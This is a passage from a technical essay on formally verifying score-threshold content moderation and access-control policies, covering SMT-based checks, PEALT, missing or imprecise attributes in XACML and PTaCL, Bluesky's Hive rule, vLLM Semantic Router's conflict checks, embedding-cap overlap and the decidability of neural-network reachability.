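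The expected direction is the opposite for the context score *n*, because more evidence of news or education should never turn an allow into a block. The original policy passes this check, but the version with R4 at the top fails because of the range between 0.80 and 0.85. Deleting R4's condition on *n* makes that version pass.

Crampton, Huth and Morisset (2013), in *Policy-Based Access Control from Numerical Evidence*, use a similar construction to check whether people can gain access by withholding information about themselves. Their formula includes two copies of every signal, one for the full request and one for the request with some signals hidden. Some policies are guaranteed to pass this check by their structure alone. For example, a policy might grant access when the lowest of several scores is at or below a limit. If the default is no lower than the other scores, revealing another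 signal can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a partial request never gets access that the full request would be denied.

### Scores that depend on each other

Treating scores as independent can produce false alarms, because some combinations of scores cannot occur. In each of Hive's heads, for example, the scores sum to 1. One head has the classes "general_nsfw", "general_suggestive" and a third for images that are neither. Suppose one rule blocks images that score at least 0.60 for the first class and another allows images that score at least 0.60 for the second. A check that treats the scores as independent would report a conflict, but no image can trigger both rules because the two scores would sum to at least 1.20. Adding the constraint "the three scores sum to 1" to the query removes the false alarm.

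Two "at least" conditions on classes in the same head can both hold only if their thresholds add up to 1 or less. With thresholds of 0.45 instead of 0.60, both rules could apply to an image with scores of 0.50, 0.47 and 0.03. The constraint that scores sum to 1 can also reveal rules that never apply, such as one that requires both classes to score at least 0.60. If the service rounds its scores, the constraint should allow for a small error, because requiring an exact sum could exclude vectors that the service returns.

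Some systems create this dependence on purpose. Liu and colleagues describe a router that compares a question with several subjects. A question about quantum tunneling scores 0.52 for mathematics and 0.89 for science. Both scores pass the threshold of 0.5, so the router applies the mathematics rule, which has higher priority. To fix this, they apply a *softmax*, which divides each score by a number called the temperature, raises *e* to the power of the result, and divides by the total so that the new scores sum to 1. With a third subject at 0.31 and a temperature of 0.1, the new scores are about 0.02 for mathematics, 0.97 for science and 0.003 for the third subject, so only the science condition holds. (The paper prints 0.24, 0.72 and 0.04.)

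The result still depends on the threshold. Under Liu and colleagues' theorem, at most one of *k* subjects' conditions can hold if the threshold is above 1/*k* and the temperature approaches zero. Their proof extends this claim to temperatures above zero, where it is false. At a temperature of 0.1, original scores of 0.600, 0.588 and 0.490 become about 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and two exceed 1/3. To ensure that at most one condition holds when scores sum to 1, the threshold must be at least one half if the condition is "more than", and above one half if it is "at least". A solver given the constraint on the sum and two of the conditions would find a counterexample immediately.

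According to Hive's *Class Descriptions*, the model scores each head independently, so no such constraint applies across heads. If *v*, *h* and *n* come from different heads, they can all equal 1, and the analysis should not assume any constraint between them.

Adding an assumption that merely seems plausible, such as that very violent content never looks educational, would remove the conflict between R1 and R2 from the analysis, but the conflict could still occur on the platform. Contradictory constraints are worse because no vector satisfies them, so every search for a violation fails and every property appears to be proved. To catch such contradictions, a solver can first check whether the constraints alone have a solution.

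### Adding scores up

A rule can also combine several scores into one number before comparing it with a threshold. Suppose a platform blocks content if 0.5*v* + 0.5*h* exceeds 0.8, where *v* is the violence score and *h* is the self-harm score. The rule blocks content with the highest possible violence score, *v* = 1.0, only if *h* is above 0.6. If *h* is 0, the total is only 0.5 and the rule allows the content.

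The boundary of this rule is a slanted line, so its region is no longer a box. On the square of possible *v* and *h* scores, the rule blocks a triangle with an area of 0.08 in the corner where both scores are high. R3's condition covers the whole square containing that triangle, with an area of 0.16. A solver can prove that the sum rule blocks nothing that R3 would not, because *v* + *h* can exceed 1.6 only if both scores exceed 0.6. Someone who replaced R3 with the sum rule to catch more content would instead halve the area that the policy blocks there.

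Lowering the threshold to just under 0.5 would let a violence score of 1.0 trigger a block by itself, but it would also block content with two scores of 0.5. Taking the maximum of the two scores avoids this because it responds to one extreme score without adding up moderate ones.

Huth and Kuo's *PEALT* presents a tool, built at Imperial College London, for analysing rules that combine numbers in this way. They apply it to evidence about trust, such as whether a downloaded program comes from a certified source. The tool's language, Peal, comes from the work of Crampton and colleagues. Each rule attaches a fixed score to a signal that is either true or false. A policy takes the minimum, maximum, sum or product of the scores of all true signals, or uses a default score if none is true. Policies can be combined by taking the minimum or maximum of their scores, and a condition compares the final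 score with a threshold.

In this language, every policy returns a number and every comparison is true or false, so policies have no gaps or conflicts of the kind found in rule lists, but their mistakes are harder to recognise. Crampton and colleagues give the example of Alice deciding whether to pay Bob, a contact on a social network. Part of her policy returns the lowest value that applies: 0.1 if the payment is large, 0.2 if one of her friends has unfriended Bob, and 0.6 if a friend vouches for him. If none applies, it returns 1. Alice pays only if both this number and a second one are above 0.5. The vouching rule is redundant, because 0.6 and 1 are both above 0.5. It also works against its purpose, because a friend's support lowers the number from 1 to 0.6.

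### What PEALT checks

PEALT translates policies into input for Z3. *Vacuity checking* tests whether a condition is always true or always false, which often indicates a mistake. For example, a content filter rule that blocks when a weighted sum exceeds 0.9 can never block anything if the weights add up to 0.9. *Refinement* tests whether one condition implies another, as the sum rule's condition implies R3's. *Threshold sensitivity* tests whether changing a threshold, say from 0.5 to 0.6, changes any outcome.

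Huth and Kuo's example policy for downloads combines two policies. The first takes the minimum of several warning scores, including 0.2 when a file's digital fingerprint does not match. The second adds up reassuring signals, such as 0.1 for using Linux and 0.1 for a recent security patch. The final score is the lower of the two results, and the condition requires it to be above 0.2. The condition is not always true, and PEALT produces a counterexample in which the fingerprint doesn't match, the user has Linux and the patch is recent. Both policies then return exactly 0.2, so the final score is not above the threshold. The same download would pass with a threshold of 0.1.

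The tool has two ways of translating a sum. The *explicit* encoding removes the numbers by listing the minimal sets of signals whose scores add up to more than the threshold. In the download example, the sum exceeds 0.2 if the user has iOS (0.2) and any one of the three other signals (0.1 each), or if all three others are true. The solver then handles only these four combinations of true/false values. The *symbolic* encoding creates a number for each signal, equal to its score when the signal is true and 0 when it is false, and the solver does the addition.

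The explicit list can become enormous. Huth and Kuo tested both encodings on majority voting, in which each of *n* signals scores 1/*n* and more than half must be true. With 27 signals, any 14 are enough, which gives about 20 million combinations. The explicit translation for 27 signals reached half a gigabyte, and generating it already took more than five minutes with 23. With the symbolic encoding, they could translate and check policies of up to 49,408 signals in at most five minutes per step.

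They also generated random policies of increasing size until one of the steps took longer than five minutes. The table shows the largest number of rules that a single policy reached.

| How the policy combines scores | Explicit encoding | Symbolic encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1,867,904 | 1,802,240 |
| Maximum | 2,101,248 | 2,162,688 |
| Sum | 144 | 5,784 |
| Product | 120 | 16 |

The symbolic encoding handles sums well, but products are much harder because the solver has to multiply unknown numbers. Adding definitions that linked the signals to each other and to other variables reduced the limit for symbolic sums to 1,848 rules and the limits for minimums and maximums to between 6,000 and 8,100. Huth and Kuo expect real policies to have at most a few hundred rules per sum or product. The solver can easily handle a content filter with a few dozen classes if it uses sums, but products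 could already be difficult.

### From signals to continuous scores

A true-or-false signal can represent a threshold condition. PEALT lets users define "recent patch" as fewer than seven days since the last update, and they could define "violent" as *v* at least 0.90 in the same way. But the signal then contributes the same amount whether *v* is 0.90 or 1.00. If "violent" and "self-harm" each contributed 0.5, the sum could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Every threshold from 0.5 up to just below 1 would have the same effect, blocking content only when both signals are true.

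Crampton and colleagues call the values at which an outcome changes "tipping points" and suggest finding them by repeatedly halving the range of possible thresholds. With continuous scores, the weighted sum can take any value from 0 to 1, so any change to the threshold within that range affects some vectors. For example, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 increases the blocked area from 0.08 to 0.18. A plain sensitivity check will therefore always show a difference, so it is more useful to determine which vectors change and how many.

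The explicit encoding cannot handle such a rule because it lists a finite number of combinations. The symbolic encoding can, since it allows a rule's score to be a constant multiplied by a variable, such as 0.5*v*. The formula remains linear, so the solver can still settle every query. Multiplying two scores, for instance to block when *v* × *h* exceeds 0.5, makes the problem nonlinear. Solvers are slower on nonlinear problems and may return "unknown".

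*Quantitative threat analysis via a logical service* (Huth and Kuo, 2014) extends the language into Peal+. In Peal+, policies can use each other's results, scores can include variables and ranges of uncertainty, and conditions can compare two policies. One example estimates the risk of renting out cars. A UK driving licence gives a trust score of 0.6 and therefore a risk of 0.4. The potential loss on a luxury car is 150,000, so the estimate is 0.4 × 150,000 = 60,000, above the company's limit of 50,000. Separate constraints state that a car cannot be both a luxury car and a compact, much like the constraint that scores in a head sum to 1. The tool also automatically runs vacuity checks on every condition.

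PEALT also checks the solver's examples independently. It inserts the values that Z3 returns into the original policy and recalculates the result, so an error in the translation or in Z3 is likely to show up. A few of about 20,000 random conditions failed this check because of a bug in Z3, which could produce wrong examples when a query followed others and involved non-linear constraints. The check doesn't cover "unsat" answers, which prove a policy free of a fault, so users still have to trust the translation and the solver for those.

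Peal+ can also find the worst case that a policy permits. In a model of an attack on internet routing, Huth and Kuo raised a limit on expected damage step by step until the solver found no more solutions, which showed that the maximum was just below 271.92. The same method could find the highest violence score that a content policy allows when there is no news context. It would converge on 0.90 for the example policy and reach 1.0 for the weighted sum.

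### Vectors that no content produces

These proofs quantify over score vectors, including ones that no text or image would receive. If no vector violates a property, no content can violate it either, as long as the scores stay within the assumed range. The proof that R4 is useless therefore holds for every photograph. When a solver does return a vector, it has found only a possible problem, because there may be no content with those scores. For example, the violence classifier might give at least 0.60 to everything that the self-harm classifier scores that high. No content would then fall in the gap, and R3 would cover posts that encourage suicide.

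The rules contain no information about which vectors occur. Liu and colleagues classify conflicts by whether detecting them requires this information. A solver can determine whether exact conditions overlap, but whether two classifiers both pass their thresholds on real inputs depends on how the classifiers behave and what people send them. A gap with a volume of 0.192 could contain a tenth of all posts or none. The proofs don't depend on the classifiers, so they remain valid after a platform retrains its classifiers, but retraining could move posts into a gap that was previously empty.

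## Worst-case analysis when scores are missing or imprecise

The proofs so far treat every score as a known number. But a classifier may time out before it returns a score, or it may score a picture 0.88 and a slightly more compressed copy 0.91. A *worst-case analysis* finds every decision that is possible given the values a missing or imprecise score might have had. Access control researchers developed this kind of analysis for requests that lack an attribute, such as the user's employer or nationality.

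### Missing attributes in XACML

Besides "permit", "deny" and "not applicable", XACML has a fourth result, "indeterminate", for errors during evaluation. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson (2011), in *The Logic of XACML*, describe the three forms it takes in version 3.0. "Indeterminate deny" means that without the error the policy could have returned deny but not permit. "Indeterminate permit" means that it could have returned permit but not deny, and "indeterminate deny permit" means that it could have returned either. The draft of a successor language, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), keeps the indeterminate result. (OASIS is the standards body behind XACML.)

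An "indeterminate" result doesn't by itself show whether anything went wrong. *Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control* (2017) points out that one of XACML's methods for combining policies also returns "indeterminate" during normal evaluation.

A missing attribute may not cause an error. According to a correction on the XACML mailing list, OASIS's *New Issue#83*, looking up an absent attribute returns an empty collection unless the policy sets the option "MustBePresent". No value matches anything in an empty collection, so a rule that denies access to a competitor's employees doesn't apply to someone whose employer is unknown, and the evaluation continues as if that person worked elsewhere.

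### Gaining access by leaving something out

PTaCL (Crampton and Morisset, 2011) is a policy language that distinguishes a missing attribute from one with the wrong value. A condition is true if the request contains the required value, false if it contains only other values for that attribute, and unknown if it contains no value for it. When a condition is unknown, PTaCL evaluates the rule once as if the condition were true and once as if it were false, and keeps both results.

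A policy can fail to detect that information is missing. In Crampton and Morisset's example, company A lets its employees read confidential files unless they also work for its competitor B. The policy refuses a request that lists both employers. If the user lists only A, the policy grants access, because the request still names an employer and the condition "employer is B" is therefore false rather than unknown. Crampton and Morisset call this an *attribute-hiding attack* and believe they were the first to identify it.

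In *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance*, Griesmayer and Morisset (2013) call a policy *resistant* if adding information to an allowed request never causes the policy to refuse it. One of their policies denies access to Austrians and allows everyone else. It isn't resistant, because a person with French and Austrian nationality can get in by giving only the French one. A second policy, which allows French nationals and denies everyone else, is resistant because leaving out a nationality can only make a person lose access.

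Their tool searches for a request that violates resistance and then for a machine-checked proof that no such request exists, but it sometimes finds neither. Attributes can also be missing for innocent reasons, such as a transmission error, an expired certificate or a wish for privacy. A non-resistant policy can wrongly grant access in those cases too, so the test is useful even when nobody is trying to cheat.

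### Every value the attribute might have had

*On missing attributes in access control* (Crampton, Morisset and Zannone, 2015) treats attribute retrieval as a process that could have returned any of several values. It shows that the decisions XACML and PTaCL give for an incomplete request can differ from the outcomes actually possible.

An evaluation can miss a possible outcome. If the French and Austrian user lists only the French nationality, PTaCL returns only "allow", although the policy would deny the complete request. An evaluation can also include an impossible outcome. Suppose one rule allows content with a context score *n* of at least 0.80 and another blocks content with a lower score. If *n* is missing, evaluating the rules one at a time treats both conditions as possibly false, so "not applicable" appears among the results. But one of the rules would always apply, because every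 number is either at least 0.80 or below it.

The *extended evaluation* avoids both errors. It adds every possible combination of missing attribute values to the request, evaluates the whole policy on each completed request, and collects the decisions. For the user who lists only French nationality, the result is "allow or deny". If the two countries prohibited dual nationality, a constraint could exclude the case where the user holds both, just as the constraint that scores sum to 1 excluded impossible combinations of Hive's classes. The method can require a lot of computation, because each value that a request might lack doubles the number of completed requests. Twenty such values produce more than a million.

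"Allow or deny" doesn't show which outcome is more likely, so Crampton, Morisset and Zannone also assign probabilities to what the retrieval returns. They then calculate the probability of each decision using PRISM, a program that analyses probabilistic models. For example, if 5% of the people listed as French were also Austrian, the policy should have denied access in 5% of these cases. This figure would not apply to attackers, because they choose what to leave out.

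An attribute can also be present but wrong. *On Attribute Retrieval in ABAC* (Morisset, Ravidas and Zannone, 2020) covers this case for attribute-based access control. It uses the error rates of sources such as sensors to calculate how accurate a policy's decisions will be, which helps in choosing between sources. The problem of choosing the best sources grows exponentially with the number of attribute values, so the paper also studies ways to estimate the accuracy.

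Sometimes a value is missing because nobody has decided it yet. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (Gheorghiu, 2026) gives the example of a conference that will appoint Alice, Bob or Carol as chair. The organisers want to prove, before the appointment, that the chair won't be able to review a certain paper. They can prove it separately for each candidate, provided that nobody else can become chair. If Dave joins the list, only his case needs a new proof.

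Gheorghiu's method also covers rules that may be added later. It searches for a proof from the existing rules, so it doesn't have to list possible additions. The proof stays valid because, in this framework, a new rule can never cancel a conclusion that the old rules support. First-match policies meet that condition only when new rules go at the end. In the example policy, a rule added after R5 affects only content that R1 to R5 leave undecided, but a rule added before R1 could reverse any of their decisions.

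### Missing scores in the example policy

A missing score could have been any number from 0 to 1, but only its position relative to the thresholds affects the decision. For *n*, it is enough to test one value below 0.80, one from 0.80 up to but not including 0.85, and one of at least 0.85. Suppose some content has *v* = 0.95 and *h* = 0.2, but *n* is missing. R1 would allow it if *n* were at least 0.80, and R2 would block it otherwise, so both decisions are possible. The table shows this case and four others.

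| Known scores | Missing score | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| *v* = 0.95, *h* = 0.2 | *n* | allow (R1) or block (R2) |
| *h* = 0.2, *n* = 0.2 | *v* | allow (R5) or block (R2) |
| *v* = 0.95, *n* = 0.2 | *h* | block (R2) |
| *h* = 0.2, *n* = 0.9 | *v* | allow (R1) |
| *h* = 0.8, *n* = 0.2 | *v* | block (R2 or R3) or default |

When only one outcome is possible, the software can decide without the missing score. In the last case, it can do so if it blocks by default.

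Some software replaces a missing score with 0. If *v* is missing and the other two scores are 0.2, the vector becomes (0, 0.2, 0.2) and R5 allows the content. As with OpenAI's text-only categories, the score doesn't show whether a classifier checked for violence. Replacing a missing *n* with 0 stops R1 from applying, so R2 may block a legitimate news report.

The strictest substitute for a missing score is 1 for a harm score and 0 for the context score, and the most permissive is the reverse. These are the extremes because the example policy is monotone in all three scores. If both substitutions lead to the same decision, the missing scores can't change it.

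The shortcut can fail if the policy isn't monotone. The version with R4 at the top blocks extremely violent content at both extremes of *n* but allows it when *n* is between 0.80 and 0.85. Testing only the extremes would miss this range, but a solver that can choose any value for *n* would find it.

To check a whole policy for such problems, an analyst can add a true-or-false variable for each score to record whether that score is present. A solver can then search for content that the policy allows even though *v* is missing. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (2016) takes a similar approach to access control. It presents the language FACPL, whose translation into SMT formulas covers missing attributes and erroneous values.

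### When a classifier call fails

Bluesky's public moderation code includes a rule, HiveLabelBlobRule, that sends images to Hive and adds labels based on the scores. In Bluesky's *automod*, the function that calls Hive returns an error if the request fails or the response has any status code other than 200 (success). In a public copy of Bluesky's rule, this error ends the rule before it adds any labels. pkg.go.dev's *visual* (2025), the documentation for the original repository, shows that both the rule and the function that calls Hive can return an error.

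Retries can prevent some of these failures. The repository's shared web client retries a request up to three times and waits 1 to 10 seconds between attempts, according to Bluesky's *Wrap robust HTTP client with OTEL*. Even if calls to Hive go through this client, the rule adds no label when the last attempt fails, not even "not checked", and doesn't send the image to a person. Unless other software handles the failure, the image looks the same to users as one that Hive classified as harmless.

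Operators could notice an outage because the code counts Hive's responses by status code. However, this count omits requests that time out without a response. Bluesky's live system may handle failures differently, since the company runs a similar but private version, according to the README of Bluesky's *hepa (indigo edition)*.

Griesmayer and Morisset describe two ways to enforce an inconclusive decision. A cautious system denies the request, while a permissive one grants it if "allow" is among the possible decisions. During a supplier outage, a cautious content platform could hold back every image, and a permissive one could publish everything unchecked.

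A platform can avoid both extremes by delaying only the content whose outcome depends on the missing score. Suppose the violence classifier fails and the software blocks by default. The example policy would still allow everything with *n* of at least 0.80 and block everything else with *h* of at least 0.60. Only content with both scores below those thresholds, which takes up 48% of the cube, would have to wait for the classifier or a human reviewer.

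### Scores with a margin of error

We can treat an imprecise score like a missing one, but with a narrower range of possible values. Suppose *h* and *n* are both 0.2 and *v* is 0.88 plus or minus 0.05, so the violence score could be anything from 0.83 to 0.93. R5 allows the content if the score is below 0.90 and R2 blocks it otherwise, so both decisions are possible. If *v* were 0.80 with the same margin, the highest possible score would be 0.85, so the policy would always allow the content.

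The analysis has to vary all the scores together. For example, suppose the software allows content by default and an item receives (0.57, 0.57, 0.20). Raising only *v* or only *h* by 0.05 doesn't change the decision, but raising both brings the item under R3, which blocks it. Because the example policy is monotone, two evaluations cover the whole range. One uses the lowest harm scores and the highest context score, and the other the highest harm scores and the lowest context score.

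The margin has to come from evidence about the classifier. Repeated measurements might show that compression changes the tested images' scores by at most 0.05, but that wouldn't limit how wrong the original scores could be. With a margin of 0.05, the analysis would still find that the policy safely allows the beheading video that scored 0.40.

### Why every threshold policy fails near its boundaries

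*Global robustness* requires that any two score vectors receive the same decision if their corresponding scores differ by no more than a small amount ε. This would be ideal, but no policy that allows some vectors and blocks others can satisfy it if scores can take any value from 0 to 1.

Any policy that allows some score vectors and blocks others violates the requirement that its decision stay the same whenever each score changes by at most ε. A straight line from an allowed vector to a blocked one can be divided into steps that change each score by at most ε, and the decision must change at some step. In the example policy, violence scores of 0.8999 and 0.9001 lead to different decisions when the other scores are 0.2. Such pairs exist however small ε is, so failing the requirement does not indicate a mistake in the rules.

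A more useful check is whether the policy handles clear cases correctly despite errors. For instance, the example policy blocks all content with *v* of at least 0.95 and *n* below 0.75, even if each score is wrong by up to 0.05. The corrected *v* is still at least 0.90 and the corrected *n* is still below 0.80, so R2 applies and R1 does not. The margin for *n* is necessary because at (0.97, 0.10, 0.78), raising the context score *n* by 0.02 makes the policy allow extremely violent content.

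Another check looks for small score changes that turn an allow directly into a block. Suppose the policy sent content to human review when *v* was at least 0.85 but below 0.95, and blocked it only at 0.95 or above. For content with *h* below 0.60 and *n* below 0.80, changing *v* by up to 0.10 could then move the content into or out of review, but not straight from allow to block. A solver would still find a direct jump at *n* = 0.80, where R1 starts to apply, so the context score also needs a review range.

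The software can also check each post as it arrives by evaluating the policy at the two extremes of the scores' margins and sending the post to review if the decisions differ. With a margin of 0.05 and the other scores at 0.2, this would send a post to review when its violence score is at least 0.85 and below 0.95. Doubling the margin would double the width of that range, up to the maximum score of 1. The effect on reviewers' workload would depend on how many posts have scores in the range.

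## Proofs about the classifiers themselves

A solver can find a set of scores that exposes a fault in the rules, but it can't determine whether any post would receive those scores, because that depends on the classifiers. Liu and colleagues try to account for the classifiers in the policy language of the Semantic Router, open-source software that sends each request to one of several language models. In this language, a condition holds when a detector's score passes a threshold. If several rules apply, the one with the highest priority takes effect.

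### Faults that depend on real content

Liu and colleagues begin with faults that a solver can find in exact rules, such as a condition that can never hold or a rule that never applies because another always takes precedence. They then add three kinds of conflict that arise only when conditions depend on machine learning.

A *probable conflict* exists if two conditions co-fire, meaning that both are true of the same content, on a non-trivial share of real inputs. In the example policy, R1 and R2 overlap on 2% of the cube of possible scores. Many posts on a war reporting site might fall in that overlap, while a recipe site might have none, so the same rules would have a probable conflict only on the first site.

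In *soft shadowing*, the higher-priority rule usually wins even when the evidence for the other rule is much stronger. R1 allows a post with a context score of 0.81 and a violence score of 0.99, although the context score barely passes its threshold. R1 doesn't shadow R2 in the ordinary sense, because R2 still blocks violent posts that lack news context.

A *calibration conflict* involves categories whose definitions don't overlap. A platform could define violence as injury to other people and self-harm as injury to oneself. A photograph of a cut arm might still score above 0.60 for both, since it doesn't show who made the cut.

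An analyst would have to make these definitions more precise before testing for the conflicts, since a "non-trivial" share could mean 0.1% of posts or 10%. Soft shadowing also compares the confidence of two detectors, which makes sense only if their scores are on the same scale. If the context classifier rarely gives high scores and the violence classifier often does, 0.81 from the first could be stronger evidence than 0.99 from the second. Liu and colleagues' main example is the physics question that scored 0.52 for mathematics and 0.89 for science. They did not measure co-firing rates, so it remains unknown how common these conflicts are in practice.

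### What the compiler checks

Liu and colleagues added several checks to the language's compiler, the program that turns written rules into a working configuration. None of these checks needs to run a classifier. One flags any subject listed under two detectors, which catches careless duplication but not calibration conflicts. In their example, the mathematics detector lists college mathematics and abstract algebra, and the science detector lists college physics and college chemistry. The lists don't overlap, so the check flags nothing, even though the physics question triggers both detectors.

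Another check flags any two rules that use the same type of detector unless one explicitly excludes the other. It would flag the mathematics and science rules and suggest the "and not math" edit. But it would also flag two rules whose detectors never fire together, because it examines only how the rules are written. A content policy with a dozen harm categories could produce dozens of such warnings, and an editor couldn't tell which ones matter.

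Policy authors can also declare that the detectors in a group are mutually exclusive. The compiler then confirms that every named detector exists, that no two share a subject and that the group has a default. It does not check that the detectors are in fact exclusive, which is left to the software that runs the policy. Another feature, tiers, ranks rules by priority and then by confidence, which could reduce soft shadowing where the detectors' scores are comparable.

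For conflicts that these checks miss, policy authors can write TEST blocks, which pair sample questions with the rules that should handle them. In one example, a question about quantum tunneling should reach the science rule. Liu and colleagues describe running these questions through the live detectors, so a test fails if its question is routed wrongly. But in the version they report implementing, the validator checks only that the named rules exist and that the questions aren't empty. The quantum tunneling test would pass those checks even if the router sent the question to the mathematics model.

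With a decision tree, the policy's author has to decide what happens when two conditions both hold, instead of assuming that they never will. Liu and colleagues' example tree has one branch for questions that are both mathematical and scientific, which go to a physics model, and separate branches for questions that are only one or the other. This approach suits harms well. A tree for the example policy could have a branch for content that shows both violence and self-harm, with its own lower thresholds, which is the purpose of R3.

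Liu and colleagues listed decision trees as future work. Later that month, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration*, described them as part of the language, with a compiler that checks whether every input reaches a decision. A June release note from vLLM (2026), the project behind the router, lists conflict detection, groups, tests and tiers among the language's new features. Chen and colleagues also point out a limit of all these checks. If a classifier gives a real jailbreak (an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules) a score of 0.05, the router makes the wrong decision, and its record of how it reached that decision shows no error.

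### Comparing detectors by angle

Some detectors are simple enough for a proof to cover every possible text. An *embedding model* converts a text into a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a direction from the centre of a sphere. Texts with similar meanings usually point in similar directions. The *cosine similarity* of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their directions, so it is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. An embedding detector compares each text's direction with a reference direction, or *centroid*, that represents a category.

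Suppose a violence detector fires when the cosine similarity to its centroid is at least 0.80. It then fires for every direction within about 36.87 degrees of the centroid, and these directions form a cap on the sphere. If a self-harm detector has the same threshold, the two caps overlap when their centroids are less than 2 × 36.87 ≈ 73.7 degrees apart.

With centroids 60 degrees apart, a direction halfway between them is 30 degrees from each. Its similarity to both is 0.87, so both detectors fire. With centroids 78.5 degrees apart, the halfway direction is about 39 degrees from each, and its similarity of 0.77 is too low for both detectors to fire. Any other direction is less similar to at least one centroid, so the detectors can never fire together. A compiler can run this test instantly using only the centroids and thresholds.

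The test also shows how to remove an overlap. For the centroids 60 degrees apart, raising both thresholds above 0.87 would separate the caps. It would also raise the miss rate, because each detector would stop firing for texts between 30 and 36.9 degrees from its centroid, including texts far from the other category.

If the caps don't overlap, no text in any language can trigger both detectors, and the proof requires no data about what people post. If they do overlap, the angle between the two centroids isn't enough to determine how many texts lie between them. Liu and colleagues define a probable conflict by the share of real inputs that trigger both detectors, so the cap test doesn't establish their conclusion that probable conflicts are decidable for a fixed embedding model.

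The router's embedding rules can have several reference texts, and a rule fires if the similarity to any one of them reaches the threshold, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *vLLM Semantic Router*. The region of such a rule is therefore several caps joined together, and a correct test has to compare every reference text of one rule with every reference text of the other. Averaging each rule's texts first can hide an overlap. For example, suppose a violence rule has reference texts at 0 and 40 degrees along a circle and a self-harm rule has one at 100 degrees. The violence texts average 20 degrees, which is 80 degrees from the self-harm text, so the rules appear not to overlap. But the violence text at 40 degrees is only 60 degrees from the self-harm text, which is close enough for the rules to overlap.

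### Forcing a single winner

Where caps overlap, Liu and colleagues propose applying a softmax to the group, so that its scores sum to 1. This resolves their physics example, but the threshold must be at least 1/2, not just above 1/*k*, to guarantee that at most one of the *k* detectors fires.

Ties between detectors cause problems at every temperature. If all *k* detectors in a group are tied, each receives about 1/*k*, so none passes a threshold above 1/*k* and the router uses its default. Chen and colleagues write this about tied detectors in general, but it can fail when only some of the group are tied. If two detectors in a group of four are tied and the others are far behind, the two receive almost 1/2 each. Both pass a threshold just above 1/4, and lowering the temperature only brings them closer to 1/2.

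A more basic problem for content policies is that harms are not mutually exclusive. Unlike a question, which may have one best subject, a video can be violent and encourage self-harm at the same time. Suppose its similarities are 0.90 for violence, 0.90 for self-harm and 0.30 for a harmless category. At a temperature of 0.1, the softmax turns these into 0.4994, 0.4994 and 0.0012. With a threshold of 0.5, neither harm detector fires. The softmax was added to remove conflicts, but it also causes the detectors to miss videos with more than one harm, which include some of the worst content on the platform.

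If the self-harm similarity were 0.85 instead, the scores would be about 0.62 for violence and 0.38 for self-harm. The violence detector would fire, but the self-harm detector would not, even though 0.85 passes its original threshold of 0.80. R3 in the example policy requires both scores to be at least 0.60. No content could meet that condition after a softmax, because the two scores would have to sum to at least 1.20, and softmax scores sum to 1.

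A softmax also discards how similar a text is to anything in the group, because only the differences between the similarities affect the result. A post about gardening might have similarities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10 to three harm categories. None of these is high, but at a temperature of 0.1 the first category receives 0.79 and its detector fires. Adding a harmless category to the group would help, but a long, mostly harmless post that contains one threat could then score highest for "harmless".

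The released software avoids some of these problems. According to vLLM Semantic Router's *Partitions*, each detector in a group must first match on its own. If several match, the software keeps the most confident one and drops the rest, and if none matches, it inserts the default. This guarantees a single winner without a softmax threshold, and the gardening post would get the default. The violent video, however, would keep only one of its two harm labels, so R3 would still never apply. The documentation advises against such groups when several members should remain available to the rules, which is normally the case for harm categories. The software also doesn't allow its own jailbreak and personal-data detectors in these groups.

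### Two meanings of "undecidable"

Most harm classifiers are neural networks trained to predict labels, and the regions where they fire are not neat caps. Liu and colleagues write that calibration conflicts between such classifiers are "undecidable" without knowledge of the inputs they will receive. The difficulty they describe is mostly different from undecidability in computer science, which means that no program could answer every instance of a problem correctly, even with complete information and unlimited time.

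Suppose a platform wants to know whether its violence and self-harm classifiers will both fire on more than 1% of next month's posts. The answer depends on the posts as well as the classifiers, since the same two classifiers could both fire on 5% of posts on one site and 0.01% on another. A sample of posts would help the platform estimate the rate, which it can't work out from the classifiers alone, even with a faster computer or a better algorithm.

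Whether *any* input makes both classifiers fire, however, doesn't depend on what people post. If a classifier reads at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of exactly ten tokens. The question is decidable, because a program could in principle try all of these and the shorter inputs, but trying them all would take far too much computation.

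Many neural networks consist of *ReLU* units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0. If we fix which units pass on their input, the network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. Checking every combination therefore settles whether an input can produce a given output, such as two scores above their thresholds. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Better methods exist, but *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check, but no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

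*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with only four units per layer. It becomes undecidable when the network repeatedly takes its own output as its next input, with no limit on the number of rounds. Such a network can simulate any computer program, so predicting its behaviour is as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A harm classifier normally processes each post once, through a fixed number of layers, so the undecidability result doesn't apply to it.

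Similar results hold for transformers, the networks behind most text classifiers. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study the problem of deciding whether any input makes a transformer encoder return a chosen output. The problem is undecidable for an idealised class of encoders that accept texts of any length. It becomes decidable if texts have a maximum length, or if the network stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits. Real classifiers usually meet both conditions. But the problem with fixed-width numbers is still NEXPTIME-hard, and NEXPTIME is believed to be a much harder class than NP. Low precision can even make verification harder. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) notes that verification is PSPACE-hard for some networks that use low-precision arithmetic, compared with NP-complete for idealised ReLU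 networks.

Many classifiers produce their final score with a smooth function such as the sigmoid, which raises another difficulty. With exact arithmetic, some questions about these functions lead to equations with exponentials, and whether a program can always solve such equations depends on unproven mathematical hypotheses. Bournez and colleagues avoid this by allowing a small tolerance around the target output. With that tolerance, the problem is NP-complete for sigmoid networks with six units per layer.

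The table separates the cases for two classifier conditions.

| Question | What prevents an answer |
|---|---|
| Can both hold for some text of at most 512 tokens? | cost, since a finite search would settle it |
| Will both hold for more than 1% of next month's posts? | missing information about the posts |
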